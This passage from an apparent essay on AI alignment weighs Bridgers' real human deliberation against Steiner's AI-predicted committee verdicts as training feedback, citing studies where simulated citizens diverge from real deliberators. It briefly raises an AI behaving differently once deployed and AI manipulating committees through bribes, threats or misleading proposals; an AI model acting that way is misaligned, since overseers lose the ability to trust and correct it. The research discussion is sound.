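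Bridgers and colleagues want to combine several of these remedies. When Steiner objected that people are often wrong about their own values, Bridgers replied that human input could include expert judgement from different cultures, deliberation, incentives for careful thought, and AI help to counter biases. Her example was writing a constitution, a set of principles for an AI to follow. Selected and trained people would discuss a series of questions. An AI would turn their answers into draft principles and show how it would apply them. The people would criticise the draft, and the AI could point out where their criticisms contradicted what they had said earlier.

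Steiner thinks that making people more accurate is "doomed" as a main strategy, because people are inconsistent even in neutral settings and their conclusions depend on what they happen to read. He proposes that AI instead learn a notion of human values that is robust to inconsistency and disagreement. He argues that a committee reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, so a sufficiently capable AI could predict its verdict, and if the prediction were accurate, it could serve as feedback without the committee having to meet.

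This would remove all three pressures on raters, since a predicted committee could take as long as it needed, consult any expert and cost almost nothing. In reply, Bridgers and colleagues argue that people would have to check the predictions for accuracy and keep checking them, because values change and an AI might behave differently once it was in use.

Simulated deliberation needs to be checked against real deliberation. Wali and Tayyab gave five AI models the profiles of people from America in One Room and had them answer the survey before and after reading balanced briefings. GPT-5.1's simulated voters became 0.50 points more hostile to the other party, whereas the real voters had become 0.21 points less hostile. Three other models' voters became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as the real voters, and the fifth model's voters hardly changed. When GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0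 Flash read about pasta, gardening and chess instead of the briefings, their simulated voters became 0.75 points less hostile.

The comparison isn't perfect, because the real voters had also talked to each other. But simulated discussion has similar problems. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) used six models, including the recent GPT-6-sol, to simulate citizens debating Korean policy questions in groups of six. Between 35% and 50% of the simulated citizens changed sides. When they couldn't see what the others wrote, the groups' final positions were nearly the same for five of the six models. The debates looked respectful and responsive, but much of the change in opinion had nothing to do with what anyone else had said.

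Jang and colleagues also built simulated citizens from the survey records of 498 real people in a 2017 South Korean deliberation about two nuclear reactors. The simulation matched neither the participants' starting opinions nor how those opinions changed. The models ran with their reasoning switched off, which may have made the simulation less accurate.

Two other studies started from people's actual first answers, which should have made prediction easier. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used AI groups to replay 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle. In the fairest comparisons, the AI groups reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people had. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), two copies of GPT-4o debated 336 remarks that two experts had labelled differently, starting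 from the experts' labels. They reached the experts' actual joint decision only about half the time, which is no better than picking one of the two labels at random if the experts always settled on one of them.

Researchers found all these failures by comparing the simulations with records of real people, which supports the reply to Steiner. This doesn't refute his proposal, because he was writing about future AI that is much better at predicting people, and checking it wouldn't require a committee for every decision. If an AI had correctly predicted the verdicts of hundreds of real committees without having seen them, it would be reasonable to rely on it for similar questions. Bridgers and colleagues accept that human input could then be more limited.

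The committees used for checking have to judge well, because an accurate prediction of people with three minutes and no knowledge of dementia would reproduce their mistakes. Someone would have to give the real committees enough time, information and independence, which is the work Bridgers wants to do. Steiner argues that real human control exposes an AI system to more manipulation than predicted control does. He may be right about bribes and threats, but prediction doesn't protect against misleading proposals. If a persuasive falsehood would fool the real committee, an accurate prediction will contain the same error.

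Steiner's objection about reading lists also applies to his own proposal, since somebody has to choose what the predicted committee reads. But if the predictions were accurate, a developer could run the same committee a thousand times with different readings and framings, a large advantage over any real committee. If it advised a driving assessment for the father nearly every time, the developer would have good reason to train on that verdict. If the verdict changed with the readings, the developer would know the question was unsettled.

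Researchers can check an AI's prediction of a weekend of discussion by comparing it with a real one. Prediction would be most useful for much longer deliberations, such as a committee reflecting for ten years, but those predictions are the hardest to check. Researchers would have to assume that an AI that predicts short deliberations well also predicts long ones.
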